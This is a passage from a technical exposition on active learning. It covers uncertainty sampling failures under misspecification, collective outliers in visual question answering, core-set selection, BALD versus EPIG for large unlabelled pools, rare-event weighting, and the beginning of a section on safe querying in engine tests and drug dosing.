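The first few random labels will probably come from the two large groups, which puts the threshold somewhere between them. If group 3 is closer to the threshold than group 2, the learner queries group 3, soon finds the point where "no" changes to "yes", and keeps querying there. Group 2 is further left, where the classifier predicts "no" with high probability, so the learner never queries it. The classifier therefore gets all of group 2 wrong, an error of 5%. A threshold between groups 1 and 2 would misclassify only the left half of group 3, an error of 2.5%. More labels do not help, because they all come from group 3.

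Density weighting does not help, because groups 2 and 3 are the same size and the entropy in group 2 is close to zero. Estimating the error on the other documents also fails, because the classifier making the estimate is wrong about group 2. The underlying problem is misspecification, since no single threshold can fit all four groups.

Langford's remedy is to give every input some chance of being queried and to weight the labels to correct for uneven chances. If the learner queries an input with probability p, its label counts 1/p times in training. Suppose 1,000 inputs arrive one at a time, and the learner labels everything in group 3 and a random tenth of the rest. It requests about 145 labels, about five of them in group 2. Each of those five counts ten times, so the learner estimates that its threshold misclassifies about 50 inputs, which is the correct 5%. With so few labels, the estimate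 is typically off by about 20 inputs. But given enough data, the learner will find the best threshold as long as p is never zero.

Langford sets p by comparing the best classifier so far with the best one that gives the new input the opposite label. If their estimated error rates are close, the learner requests the label. If they are far apart, p shrinks as more data arrive. For an input in group 2, the second classifier is the threshold between groups 1 and 2. Its error rate is at most 2.5 percentage points higher on the evidence from group 3, so the learner keeps checking group 2 for a long time.

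Mussmann and Liang proved that, under certain conditions, each query in ordinary uncertainty sampling moves the classifier on average in a direction that lowers its true error rate. The process can therefore get stuck at a boundary where every small change makes the error worse, such as the threshold in the middle of group 3, even if a distant boundary would be much better.

Mussmann and Liang demonstrated this with two classes made up of four clusters, containing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the data. Starting from one labelled input per class, uncertainty sampling ended with an error just above 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the starting pair. Logistic regression trained on random data had an error of 18%, which is worse than the best of these runs. Inputs far from the boundary also influence logistic regression, and here they pulled it away from the boundary with the fewest errors. In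 tests on 25 real datasets, Mussmann and Liang found that the starting set mattered less as it grew, and they recommend starting with more than one random example per class. In Langford's example, ten random labels miss group 2 about 60% of the time, while a hundred miss it less than 1% of the time.

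## Questions about images that no model learns to answer

In Langford's example, a learner that only chooses inputs near its decision boundary never checks a group of inputs it gets wrong. Learners have the opposite problem in visual question answering, where a model answers written questions about photographs. They keep choosing groups of questions they get wrong, and the labels do not improve their answers.

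Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, discovered this while trying to find out why active learning did no better than random choice on four datasets:

| Dataset | Questions in the pool | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| VQA-Sports | 5,000 | 20 |
| VQA-Food | 4,000 | 20 |
| VQA-2 | 400,000 | 3,130 |
| GQA | 900,000 | 1,842 |

People wrote the questions in VQA-2, and the sports and food sets are small subsets of it. GQA contains synthetic questions about how objects in a picture relate to one another.

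The five models ranged from logistic regression to LXMERT, a transformer pretrained on images and text. Besides random choice, Karamcheti and colleagues tried seven ways of choosing questions. Two used the confidence or entropy of a single network. Two more, one of them BALD, ran the network ten times, switching off different random parts each time (dropout), and treated the results as predictions from ten models. The other three were versions of core-set selection, which spreads the labels over the pool. Each run started with labels for 5% to 50% of the pool and added another 10% per round.

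Active learning almost never beat random choice. On VQA-Sports, picking the examples the model was least confident about helped one of the older networks slightly, but with LXMERT the active methods did worse than random choice. No method beat random choice on VQA-2 or GQA. With half of VQA-2 already labelled, the other 200,000 labels raised accuracy by only 2%, so Karamcheti and colleagues began to suspect that the data was the problem.

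### Mapping what a model learns

They examined the data with dataset cartography, a method from Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*. A network passes through its training data several times, and after each pass the method records the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The average of these probabilities is the example's confidence, and their standard deviation is its variability. Three invented examples show the main patterns:

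| Probability of the correct label after each pass | Confidence | Variability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 (easy) | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.70 (ambiguous) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.02, 0.05, 0.04, 0.05 (hard to learn) | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

In the text datasets that Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped, hard-to-learn examples often had wrong labels. In VQA-2, 25–30% of the questions were hard to learn, far too many for labelling errors to explain. Most of them were collective outliers, which are groups of examples that resemble one another but differ from the rest of the data. Karamcheti and colleagues describe four such groups:

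- questions that require reading, such as "What is the word on the wall?";
- questions that require outside knowledge, such as what a symbol on a car's bonnet stands for;
- questions with several correct answers, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf holds many things;
- questions that require several steps of reasoning about where objects are.

The first two groups come from VQA-2 and the last two from GQA. Karamcheti and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen hard-to-learn questions from these datasets, and every one belonged to such a group.

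Whether a question is an outlier depends on the model. The networks in these experiments used image features built for recognising objects, so they could not read signs no matter how many labelled signs they were trained on. Current vision-language models read signs easily, but no model can tell from the photograph which object on the shelf the questioner had in mind.

Karamcheti and colleagues also sorted the chosen questions by confidence and called those below 0.25 "impossible". Random choice picked them in proportion to their numbers. BALD and the least-confidence rule picked a large share of them early on and turned to easier questions only as the impossible ones ran out. (The paper plots these shares but gives no percentages.)

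### Removing the outliers

Karamcheti and colleagues tested whether the outliers were the cause by removing the questions with the lowest product of confidence and variability and running active learning again. When they removed half of the pool, active learning was up to two or three times as label-efficient as random choice. The advantage was smaller when they removed a quarter and smaller still when they removed a tenth.

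This is good evidence that the composition of the pool matters, but it does not isolate the effect of the outliers. Hard-to-learn questions made up at most 30% of VQA-2, so at least two fifths of the removed half must have been other questions. The table above suggests that these were easy questions, which also have a low product because their variability is close to zero.

*Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference* (Snijders, Kiela and Margatina, 2023) found a similar pattern in text. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The pool held 60,000 sentence pairs from three collections, and the learner chose 4,000 of them to be labelled. No active method consistently beat random choice. Removing the quarter of the pool with the lowest products raised accuracy on a fourth, unseen collection from 75.6% to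 77.8% for an entropy rule and from 74.3% to 75.8% for BALD. Random choice stayed at about 74%. These gains are about as large as the variation between runs, but both methods also improved on most of the other test sets.

### Why BALD keeps choosing them

BALD is supposed to ignore noise and pick only questions whose answers the model would learn from. Suppose a photograph shows a sign, and half of the ten dropout networks give "stop" a probability of 0.8 and "exit" 0.2, while the other half do the reverse. Because the networks disagree, the BALD score, which is the expected information gain, is 0.28 bit. What the sign says has a correct answer, but a network that cannot read learns almost nothing from the label "stop" about the next sign. The networks disagree again on that sign, and the score is again 0.28 bit.

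The model class is misspecified, since no setting of the network's parameters reads text. BALD mistakes this for ignorance that more labels would cure.

Networks can disagree about a question with low variability because variability tracks only the probability of the correct answer. With 3,130 possible answers, each network can give its highest probability to a different wrong answer while all of them give the correct one a probability near zero.

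Karamcheti and colleagues did not test density weighting, but it would not obviously help, because collective outliers resemble many other questions. Suppose a pool contains two groups of unanswerable questions, each with 15% of the pool, and fourteen groups of answerable ones, each with 5%. If questions have a similarity of 0.4 within a group and 0 between groups, the average similarity to the pool is 0.06 for an unanswerable question and 0.02 for an answerable one. Density weighting would therefore triple the weight of unanswerable questions relative to answerable ones. Averaging over only the nearest 20 neighbours would remove this bias, but the weighting would still not favour answerable questions, because both kinds would score as equally typical.

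### Covering the pool with core-set selection

Core-set selection does not use uncertainty. Sener and Savarese (2017) proposed it in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* because a network needs labels in large batches, and the most uncertain images in a batch tend to be near-duplicates. Their method chooses images to minimize the covering radius, which is the largest distance from any image in the pool to its nearest labelled image. A simple approximation repeatedly adds the image farthest from its nearest labelled image, and the resulting radius is at most twice the smallest possible.

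They justify this with a bound. If the network makes no errors on the labelled images, then with high probability

gap between average loss on the pool and on the labelled images ≤ δ(a + bLC) + a term that shrinks as the pool grows.

Here δ is the covering radius, a and b limit how fast the loss and the label probabilities change with distance, L is the largest possible loss, and C is the number of classes. In their tests on three image tasks, the method beat random choice and every other method they tried.

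A rule that minimises the largest distance tends to select isolated points. Suppose 50 images lie at position 0 on a line, 49 at position 4 and one at position 10. One image at 0 already has a label, and the learner can request one more.

| Next label | Largest distance | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| The lone image at 10 | 4 | 1.96 |
| An image at 4 | 6 | 0.06 |

Core-set selection picks the lone image and leaves 49 others far from any labelled image. Sener and Savarese recognised this weakness and proposed a more elaborate version that can leave up to one image in 10,000 uncovered. At that rate, it could leave out 40 of the 400,000 questions in VQA-2, but at least 100,000 of them were hard to learn.

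Equilbey (2026), in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, compared core-set selection with a rule that minimises the average distance. On a pool of 2,000 handwritten digits, core-set selection left a larger average distance than random choice. The average-distance rule gave higher accuracy than random choice on both pools of digit images, whichever measure of distance it used. Core-set selection gave lower accuracy than random choice on the larger pool when the distances came from raw pixels, but higher accuracy on both pools when the distances came from a network retrained after each batch.

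Equilbey also shows that the bound is uninformative in practice. Even without the factor C, it is tighter than the trivial limit L only if the radius is smaller than the distance between the two closest images with different labels. With distances measured in pixels, core-set selection had to label 54% of the smaller pool and about 90% of the larger one to reach a radius that small.

Sener and Savarese had tried choosing cluster centres, which is similar to minimising average distance, and found it ineffective. They thought the initial random labels already covered the areas around the centres. Equilbey's rule takes existing labels into account, which may explain the different result.

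Neither form of coverage avoids collective outliers. If 30% of the pool consists of unanswerable questions, a rule that covers the pool evenly will use roughly 30% of its labels on them, as random selection would. Core-set selection may use more. Karamcheti and colleagues suggest that the network never learns a useful representation of these questions, so they keep looking different from everything labelled so far and the learner keeps picking them.

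### Filtering without all the labels

One objection to removing hard questions is that the learner must first identify them. Confidence and variability are defined using the correct label, and Karamcheti and colleagues built their maps by training on the entire labelled pool. Anyone who already has all those labels doesn't need active learning. Karamcheti and colleagues present the removal as a way to diagnose the problem, not to fix it.

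A learner can still map its labelled examples and look for similar ones in the pool. Karamcheti and colleagues propose training a classifier to separate learnable from unlearnable questions and updating it after each round. *Cartography Active Learning* (2021) uses training dynamics to select examples near the boundary between ambiguous and hard-to-learn ones.

For large groups, this approach need not require many labels. A random sample of 1,000 questions from VQA-2 would contain about 250 to 300 hard ones, and questions about words on signs are easy to recognise from their wording. Timing is a greater difficulty, because a network trained on only 1,000 questions is uncertain about almost every question, so its map cannot separate the questions it will never learn to answer from those it has not learned yet.

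*Training Ensembles with Inliers and Outliers for Semi-supervised Active Learning* (Stojnić, Laskar and Tolias, 2023) avoids this difficulty by having annotators identify the outliers. The task was to distinguish 25 breeds of dog in a pool where up to 90% of the images showed something else. The first batch of 500 labels was random, so in a pool with 80% outliers about 400 of those labels would be "none of these". Stojnić and colleagues kept these labels, trained five networks with an extra class for outliers, and then queried the images on which the networks disagreed most.

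Without the extra class, the disagreement rule picked many outliers and accuracy dropped sharply. Adding the class noticeably reduced the number of outliers the rule picked. Explicitly filtering out predicted outliers then hardly improved the results further, though it helped a lot when the learner chose by entropy or at random. The method that picked the fewest outliers did poorly when the pool contained few of them, so avoiding outliers was not enough by itself.

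This remedy would not transfer directly to visual question answering. An annotator who sees a stop sign answers "stop", and nothing marks the question as one the network cannot learn to answer. Annotators could flag questions that require reading or outside knowledge, but someone would have to know in advance which skills the model lacks.

Filtering out examples on which a model has low confidence can also remove useful ones. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on one third of WinoGrande, a set of common-sense puzzles. The model reached 77.9% accuracy when trained on the hardest-to-learn third, compared with 73.3% when trained on a random third. Snijders and colleagues found that hard examples can either help or harm training. Training only on hard and impossible pairs reduced accuracy on one collection from 86% to 34%, about the level of guessing among three labels. On the most difficult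 collection, medium and hard pairs worked better than easy and medium ones (39.1% against 36.9%).

### Data selection for large models

Recent work on language models mostly asks which examples to train on when the answers are already available, so it tests the scores but saves no labelling. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, compared five measures of difficulty, including confidence and variability, with random choice. On three question-answering datasets, random choice was consistently competitive and often best. They also selected from 50,000 examples of Tülu 3, a varied collection of instructions and answers:

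| Way of choosing | Reasoning test, 1% of the data | Reasoning test, 5% | Programming test, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variability | 7.5 | 49.7 | 30.6 |
| Least probable answers | 11.5 | 47.2 | 31.4 |
| Random | 47.4 | 48.8 | 37.5 |
| One example from each cluster | 48.6 | 48.8 | 40.2 |
| All the data | 48.5 | 48.5 | 45.9 |

Pandia and colleagues attribute the failures to poor coverage. On the question-answering datasets, accuracy tended to be lower the less a subset resembled the full data (rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90). Coverage is probably not the whole explanation. When they took the least probable answer from each cluster instead of a random one, which keeps the coverage the same, the results did not improve and were worse for small subsets. This could be because some of the hardest examples were mislabelled or unlearnable, but they did not check.

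Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, studied a setting closer to active learning, in which a judge compares pairs of a model's answers and the model trains on the verdicts. Their active method, which chose prompts by entropy and then the pairs of answers that the model itself scored furthest apart, gave little or no gain over random pairs and took about 20 times as long per round. The exception was a small model that sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs, but not when trained on actively selected ones. Oh and colleagues think random pairs work well because a pretrained model's own answers are already informative enough, and they do not blame outliers for the lack of gain. They tested only one active method, on models with up to 7 billion parameters.

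Selection does beat random selection when the score measures usefulness for a stated goal. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) selects data using samples from the target tasks and outperforms random selection. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025), which ties selection to a validation set, beats both random selection and selecting the most uncertain examples. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) favours examples that, when placed in the prompt, make other difficult tasks easier. On nearly every test, training on a tenth of the data chosen this way gave better results than training on the full set.

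*Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) scores each training example for a model that takes images by how much the image helps the model predict the answer. Training on the highest-scoring 70% of examples gave 32.3 points on one general test of visual ability, compared with 27.3 for a random 70%, although the random subset did slightly better on some tests of false descriptions. If a network cannot read, a photograph of a sign does not help it predict the word on the sign, so this score would rank a question about that word low, while entropy would rank it high. But computing the score requires the correct answer, so a learner cannot use it to decide which questions to label.

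## Searching very large pools of unlabelled data

Removing hard questions from a pool can help a learner, and adding inputs can harm it, even if the new inputs come from the same source as the old ones. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) showed this harm for BALD, which scores a query by its expected information gain about the model's parameters. As they enlarged the pool, the classifiers trained on BALD's choices became less and less accurate. This is a problem because people often use active learning when they have an enormous pool of images, recordings or text from the web.

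### Why a larger pool makes BALD worse

The inputs in their experiment were artificial points with two coordinates, and an S-shaped curve separated the two classes. The points came from a Student's t distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but puts more points far from the centre. Half of the points lie within 1.1 units of the centre. About 0.7% lie more than 5 units away, and this share stays the same in a pool of any size. The number of distant points does not:

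| Points in the pool | Expected number beyond 5 units | Typical distance of the farthest point |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 7.7 |
| 10,000 | 71 | 12.5 |
| 100,000 | 707 | 19.9 |

A learner that labels 50 random points will pick one of these distant points about once in every three runs. BALD ranks the whole pool and takes the highest-scoring points, so its choices depend on the number of distant points rather than their share of the pool. In a pool of 100, BALD soon runs out of distant points and has to label points nearer the centre, but in a pool of 100,000 it could use its whole labelling budget on them.

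Distant points score highly because the model is a Gaussian process with a length-scale of 1. A point five units from every labelled point is almost uncorrelated with all of them, so its score reaches the maximum of about 0.69 bit. Its label gives information about the function within a unit or two of that point, where there are hardly any test inputs.

Bickford Smith and colleagues ran the experiment 100 times with a pool of 100,000 inputs, starting from two labelled points per class and stopping at 50 labels. BALD did far worse than random selection. The pool and the test data came from the same distribution, so a mismatch between them cannot be the cause. Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal (2021) had already pointed out in *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* that BALD has no term for any input distribution. In their one-dimensional example, the score is highest at plus and minus infinity,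 and only the limits of the pool keep the learner from selecting ever more extreme inputs.

Bickford Smith and colleagues object to discarding odd inputs before starting, because an input can be rare among the targets and still share features with them, in which case its label is useful. Unrepresentative images are also surprisingly hard to recognise from an estimate of how probable they are.

### Unlimited information that predicts nothing

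In a second example, a learner gains unlimited information about its model and almost none about the predictions it needs. It must predict a function at inputs between 0 and 1. Its model is a Gaussian process in which the function has mean 0 and variance 1 at every input, and the values at two inputs a distance d apart have correlation e^(−d²). Each reading includes noise with variance 1. The learner chooses a whole number M and takes M readings, at inputs M, 2M, 3M, …, M² (3, 6 and 9 when M = 3).

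A single reading has a variance of 2, half from the function and half from the noise, so it gives ½ log₂(2/1) = 0.5 bit of information about the function. This is the same amount as the first reading of the spring at a load of 1.

Neighbouring readings are M apart, so the correlation between the function's values at those points is e^(−M²), which is about 0.0001 for M = 3 and less than 10⁻⁴³ for M = 10. The readings are therefore almost independent, and their information adds up to about M/2 bits. This total grows without limit as M increases, because the "parameters" of a Gaussian process are the function's values at all inputs, and there is always another unexplored stretch to learn about.

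The reading at M is the closest to the region of interest, at a distance of M − 1 from the region's nearest input, x = 1. It gives −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits of information about the function's value at x = 1, where r² = ½e^(−2(M−1)²) is the squared correlation between the reading and that value. The other readings are too far away to add anything noticeable.

| M | Readings at | Information about the function | Information about its value at x = 1 |
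|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 4 | 1.0 bit | 0.05 bit |
| 3 | 3, 6, 9 | 1.5 bits | 0.0001 bit |
| 5 | 5, 10, …, 25 | 2.5 bits | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ bit |
| 10 | 10, 20, …, 100 | 5.0 bits | less than 10⁻⁷⁰ bit |

A proof also has to show that the many tiny correlations stay small in total. There are fewer than M² pairs of readings, and each pair's correlation is at most e^(−M²), so the total is below M²e^(−M²). This bound is about 0.001 for M = 3 and practically zero for M = 10, because the exponential shrinks much faster than the number of pairs grows. The same reasoning applies to the correlations between the readings and the region of interest. As M grows, BALD goes to infinity and the information about any prediction between 0 and 1 goes to zero.

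A learner that maximises BALD tends to spread its readings out like this, because overlap between readings lowers their joint BALD score. In the spring model, the learner can't learn about the parameters without improving its predictions, because anything it finds out about the slope improves its predictions for every load. Large neural networks are probably closer to the Gaussian process than to the spring model, since many of their parameters are redundant.

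### Scoring a query by its effect on predictions

Bickford Smith and colleagues keep the idea of information gain but change the unknown. They draw a random input x* from the target distribution and ask how much a query would reveal about its label y*. Before the query, the uncertainty about that label is H[y* | x*, D]. After the learner queries x and observes y, it is H[y* | x*, x, y, D]. The learner knows neither y nor which target will come up, so it averages over both:

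EPIG(x) = average over x* and y of (H[y* | x*, D] − H[y* | x*, x, y, D]).

This is the expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. It equals the mutual information between the label of the query and the label of a random target, which the learner can compute from joint probabilities:

EPIG(x) = average over x* of the sum over y and y* of p(y, y*) log₂[p(y, y*) / (p(y) p(y*))].

If the two labels are independent, the joint probability p(y, y*) equals the product p(y) p(y*). Every logarithm is then zero, so the query provides no information about that target.

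Input B from the earlier comparison of noise and ignorance had a BALD score of 0.53 bit because half of the models gave "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the other half gave it 0.1. Suppose that for one target input, every model gives "yes" the same probability as it does for B. The labels of B and the target then agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and B's label provides 0.32 bit of information about the target's label. For a second target, every model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. Finding out which half of the models is right would not change that prediction, so B's label provides no information about the second target's label. If a quarter of the targets are like the first and the rest are like the second, B's EPIG score is 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.08 bit. If all targets are like the second, its EPIG score is zero, while its BALD score is still 0.53 bit.

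In *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth (2024) adapted an older result to show that EPIG can never exceed BALD. This is because a query's label gives information about a target only through the model's parameters. The difference between the two scores is the information the query's label would still give about the parameters if the learner already knew the target's label.

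MacKay's region criterion is a forerunner of EPIG for fixed points of interest and normally distributed posteriors. Averaging the variance over a region serves the same purpose for sensors. EPIG needs only a model that can make joint predictions for two inputs. Choosing the query with the highest EPIG also minimises the expected logarithmic loss on the targets, which is close to what Roy and McCallum did with text. But that expectation is computed from the model's own predictions, so a misspecified model can still give wrong estimates of which labels will help.

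### The cost of the calculation

To estimate EPIG, the learner draws K models from its posterior and T inputs from the target distribution. For each candidate and each target, it multiplies every model's probabilities for the two labels and averages the products over the K models to get the table of joint probabilities in the formula. The table already includes the effect of updating on the candidate's label, because models that gave the observed label a high probability contribute more to the entries for that label. The learner therefore avoids the repeated updates that Roy and McCallum's method needed.

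In classification, the computation per candidate grows in proportion to K for BALD and T × K for EPIG, where K is the number of models and T is the number of targets. With 100 of each, EPIG needs 10,000 joint predictions per candidate, while BALD needs 100 single ones. In regression, estimating BALD by sampling can take about as much computation as EPIG, but both scores have exact formulas if all predictions are normally distributed.

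Choosing several inputs to label at once is harder. Kirsch and colleagues note that EPIG is not submodular, so the 63% guarantee for greedy choices does not apply, and that scoring a whole batch quickly takes too much computation. They propose a variant called JEPIG, which considers all the targets jointly. JEPIG takes the BALD score of a batch and subtracts the BALD score the batch would have if the learner had also been trained on the labels of all the targets. For a useless outlier, the two scores are nearly equal, so the difference is close to zero. To approximate the second score, they train another network on the first network's predictions for the targets. *ALINE* (2025) extends EPIG from one query to a whole sequence, defining the total gain as the expected drop in uncertainty between the first prediction and the last.

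### Where the target inputs come from

EPIG needs examples of target inputs but not their labels. For instance, a hospital that cannot share its patients' scans with annotators could still use them as targets while the annotators label public scans. Kirsch and colleagues mention protein folding, where the targets could be complex human proteins and the pool could hold simpler ones that are easier to crystallise.

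Sometimes the learner knows only how often each class will occur. It can then draw targets from the pool with unequal probabilities. The weight of an input is the sum, over the classes, of

(share of the class among the targets) × (model's probability of the class for this input) / (average of that probability over the pool).

Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of all ten handwritten digits, but the task is to tell 1s from 7s, which will occur equally often. If the model gives an image a probability of 0.9 of being a 1 and 0 of being a 7, its weight is 0.5 × 0.9/0.1 = 4.5. An image that is almost certainly a 4, with a probability of 0.01 each for 1 and 7, has a weight of 0.1. The learner is therefore 45 times as likely to use the first image as a target. The method assumes that the 1s in the pool look like the 1s in the task, and it relies on a model that may be poor at the start.

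If the targets are unknown, the learner can draw them at random from the pool. An isolated input then scores poorly because few of the targets resemble it. This works like density weighting, but uses the model's own correlations instead of a separate measure of similarity.

### Results with and without a known target

EPIG performed well on the pool of 100,000 points on which BALD failed. Bickford Smith and colleagues also compared the two on telescope readings, satellite images and spoken vowels, using random forests and neural networks. They treated each tree in a forest, or each run of a network with dropout, as a separate model. With 300 labels and 20 repeats, EPIG was clearly better than BALD in some of these tests and about equal in others.

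They also built three pools from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits:

| Pool | Images in the pool | Images in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Curated | 4,000 of each digit | all digits equally often |
| Unbalanced | 400 each of 0 to 4, 4,000 each of 5 to 9 | all digits equally often |
| Redundant | 4,000 of each digit | only 1s and 7s, equally often |

In the redundant pool, annotators would label all the other digits "neither", so 80% of the images were of little use. EPIG beat BALD and random choice on all three pools, and its lead over BALD was by far the largest on the redundant pool. EPIG also beat choosing by entropy.

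EPIG still performed well when the learner knew only the class proportions, and even when it drew its targets from the pool. The second result is surprising for the redundant pool, where four out of five targets would be irrelevant digits. It possibly held because these digits are still clear images that share strokes with 1s and 7s. A pool full of corrupted or unrelated files would represent the task less well.

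Kirsch and colleagues mixed handwritten digits with pictures of clothing and used only one of the two as the task. JEPIG was more accurate than BALD in every combination and chose fewer irrelevant images in all but one. On a mixture of photographs of objects and house numbers, JEPIG was more accurate in all but one combination. Here the learner had 1,000 to 2,000 unlabelled examples from the task, and larger sets of examples gave better results in the tests with digits and clothing.

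They also describe two situations in which EPIG may have no advantage over BALD. In the first, a network must start by learning general features such as edges, which it can learn from almost any image. In the second, researchers have tailored a network so closely to a task that nearly all information about its parameters is relevant to that task.

### EPIG depends on knowing what is similar

EPIG can identify useful queries only if the model captures which inputs have related labels, and a model trained on few labels often does not. In their 2024 study, Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore trained an encoder, a network that turns each input into a short list of numbers, on the unlabelled pool. They then kept the encoder fixed and trained only a small classifier on top of it, which made the predictions much better. With these models, EPIG reliably did better than random choice, whereas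 BALD sometimes did worse.

But the encoder learns from the same messy pool. In *Active Learning with Task-Driven Representations for Messy Pools*, Ashouritaklimi and Rainforth (2025) let EPIG choose from a balanced pool and varied the data used to train the encoder. The fewer relevant images that data contained, the lower the final accuracy. An encoder trained without labels captures whatever varies most, which in a messy pool may have little to do with the task. In a collection of brain scans, for example, differences between scanners can obscure the signs of a lesion. Ashouritaklimi and Rainforth propose retraining or adjusting the encoder at intervals, using the labels collected so far, and both methods clearly improved the results. They advise against doing this after every label, because EPIG's calculation assumes that only the small classifier will change.

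A similar gap affects Gaussian processes. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) notes that EPIG does not account for how a query would help estimate hyperparameters such as the length-scale. If the length-scale estimate is wrong, EPIG will overestimate or underestimate how far away a reading is informative.

Frey (2026), in *When, Where, How*, avoided training by using a tabular foundation model, a network already trained on many artificial tables. Given the labelled rows of a new table, it predicts the labels of the other rows without changing its parameters. To estimate the effect of a label, the learner adds a row with a hypothetical label and measures how the predictions for the target rows change. Frey tested this on 20 datasets, mostly with 100 labels each. The scores below are averages of Cohen's κ, which is accuracy corrected for chance agreement.

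| Way of choosing rows | κ at the end |
|---|---|
| EPIG | 0.578 |
| Rows nearest to the most uncertain targets | 0.570 |
| Smallest margin between the two likeliest labels | 0.563 |
| Rows nearest to random targets | 0.556 |
| Uncertain rows spread over the pool | 0.549 |
| Random | 0.536 |
| Core-set selection | 0.520 |

Core-set selection did worse than random choice. Most of EPIG's advantage seems to come from knowing the targets rather than the information formula. Labelling the rows nearest to uncertain targets did almost as well as EPIG, with no statistically significant difference, and took 18 seconds per run on the larger datasets, compared with 145 for EPIG.

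For about the first 40 labels, the rule that chose uncertain rows spread across the pool clearly outperformed EPIG, and EPIG overtook it only after about 60. According to Frey, EPIG starts slowly because the model's early predictions for the targets contain too little information to guide the choice. None of the pools had more than 7,000 rows, so the experiment provides little evidence about the very large pools on which BALD fails worst.

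### When the extremes are the target

EPIG weights each target by its probability. If one storm in 10,000 could break a ship, an engineer who uses ordinary weather as the target distribution gives that storm a ten-thousandth of the total weight. The learner would then avoid the conditions the engineer needs to understand.

Sapsis (2019), in *Output-weighted optimal sampling for Bayesian regression and rare event statistics*, developed a criterion for such cases. The engineer knows how often each input occurs but not how the output depends on it, and wants to estimate the probabilities of all outputs, including the rare large ones. For each candidate h, the learner calculates

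Q(h) = ∫ [p(x) / p_y(ŷ(x))] × σ²(x; h) dx

and queries the candidate with the lowest value. Here p(x) is the probability density of the input, ŷ(x) is the current prediction, p_y is the estimated density of the output, and σ²(x; h) is the variance that would remain at x after a measurement at h. Without the division by p_y, this would be the average variance over the input distribution. The division gives extra weight to inputs whose predicted output is rare. It arises because Sapsis measures progress by the difference between the logarithms of two estimated output densities, so an error in a small probability counts as much as a proportional error in a large one.

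Suppose the load on a ship equals the height of the waves, rescaled to a standard normal distribution. Under ordinary averaging, a wave three standard deviations above the mean has a ninetieth of the weight of a wave of average height. Dividing by the density of the load makes the two weights equal.

Among equally rare inputs, the criterion also favours those that produce unusual outputs. In one of Sapsis's examples, the output is 0.1x₁ − 0.5x₂, and both inputs have a standard normal distribution. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are equally rare. The first gives an ordinary output of 0.3, while the second gives −1.5, almost three standard deviations from the mean, and gets 64 times the weight. BALD would score both points equally before any measurements and, as with the spring, the measured outputs would never change its choices.

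Sapsis tested a version of the criterion on a linear function in which one input varied a lot but accounted for only 0.025% of the output's variance. Minimising the average variance and maximising the mutual information between input and output both did about as well as random choice, while the new criterion did clearly better. With 20 inputs and noisy measurements, its error was about a tenth of the others' from the first samples. On a curved function with two equally important inputs, it had no advantage.

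The learner still needs a limit on its inputs, as it did with the spring. Sapsis therefore fixed the length of the input vector in the linear tests and used the criterion to choose only its direction. The weights also depend on the current predictions. If the model wrongly predicts an ordinary load in a dangerous sea, the criterion gives that sea no extra weight, and the learner may not measure there in time to correct the error.

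The same idea can protect rare classes. If 1% of a company's messages report a dangerous fault, the company can specify that half of the targets are fault reports, which multiplies their weight by 50. *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) derives a version of EPIG with a separate weight for each outcome, so that uncertainty about a fault can count for more than uncertainty about a late delivery. All of these methods require a person to decide beforehand what is important.

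### The target of a scientist who seeks a general law

A scientist who wants a law that holds everywhere has no obvious target distribution. If the form of the law is certain and only its constants are unknown, the constants can be the target. Bickford Smith and colleagues accept that parameters often matter in their own right in statistics. When they do, BALD is a natural choice. For example, it suits estimating a spring's stiffness, as long as the loads stay within the range where the law holds.

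If the form of the law is uncertain, the scientist might spread the targets evenly over all possible conditions, but what counts as even depends on the scale. For wavelengths between 1 and 100 units, an even spread on a linear scale puts 9% of the targets below 10, while one on a logarithmic scale puts half of them there. If the range has no upper limit, an even spread is impossible.

Drawing the targets from conditions that people encounter is worse for this purpose. Suppose a physicist is unsure whether Newton's formula for momentum or Einstein's is right. At 30 kilometres per second, the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, the two differ by five parts in a billion. At half the speed of light, Newton's value is 13% too low. If the targets are everyday speeds, EPIG assigns almost no value to a measurement at half the speed of light, because the result would hardly change the target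 predictions. That is correct for an engineer who designs trains, but it doesn't help the physicist choose between the formulas.

The physicist can instead choose measurements by how much they are expected to reveal about which of the two theories is correct, as in MacKay's model-comparison criterion. If both theories start with a probability of one half, a precise measurement at half the speed of light would provide almost 1 bit of information, and a measurement at the speed of a train would provide practically none. This works only because the physicist already has Einstein's formula to compare with Newton's.

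## Testing engines and dosing patients

Active learning can cause physical harm when it chooses engine settings or drug doses. A bad setting can burst a fuel line on the test bench, and a bad dose can put a patient in intensive care, whereas a badly chosen document or photograph wastes only one label. The learner gets evidence that a setting or dose is dangerous by trying it, so the harm happens before the learner has the data to avoid it.

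Expected information gain (EIG) has no term for damage. A learner studying a spring chooses the heaviest permitted load even if it will snap the spring. An unsafe query may also yield less information than a safe one. In the fuel system of a petrol engine, for example, the operator can't take a steady reading beyond the pressure limit, so the learner uses up a query and learns only that it failed.

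### A limit on the probability of harm

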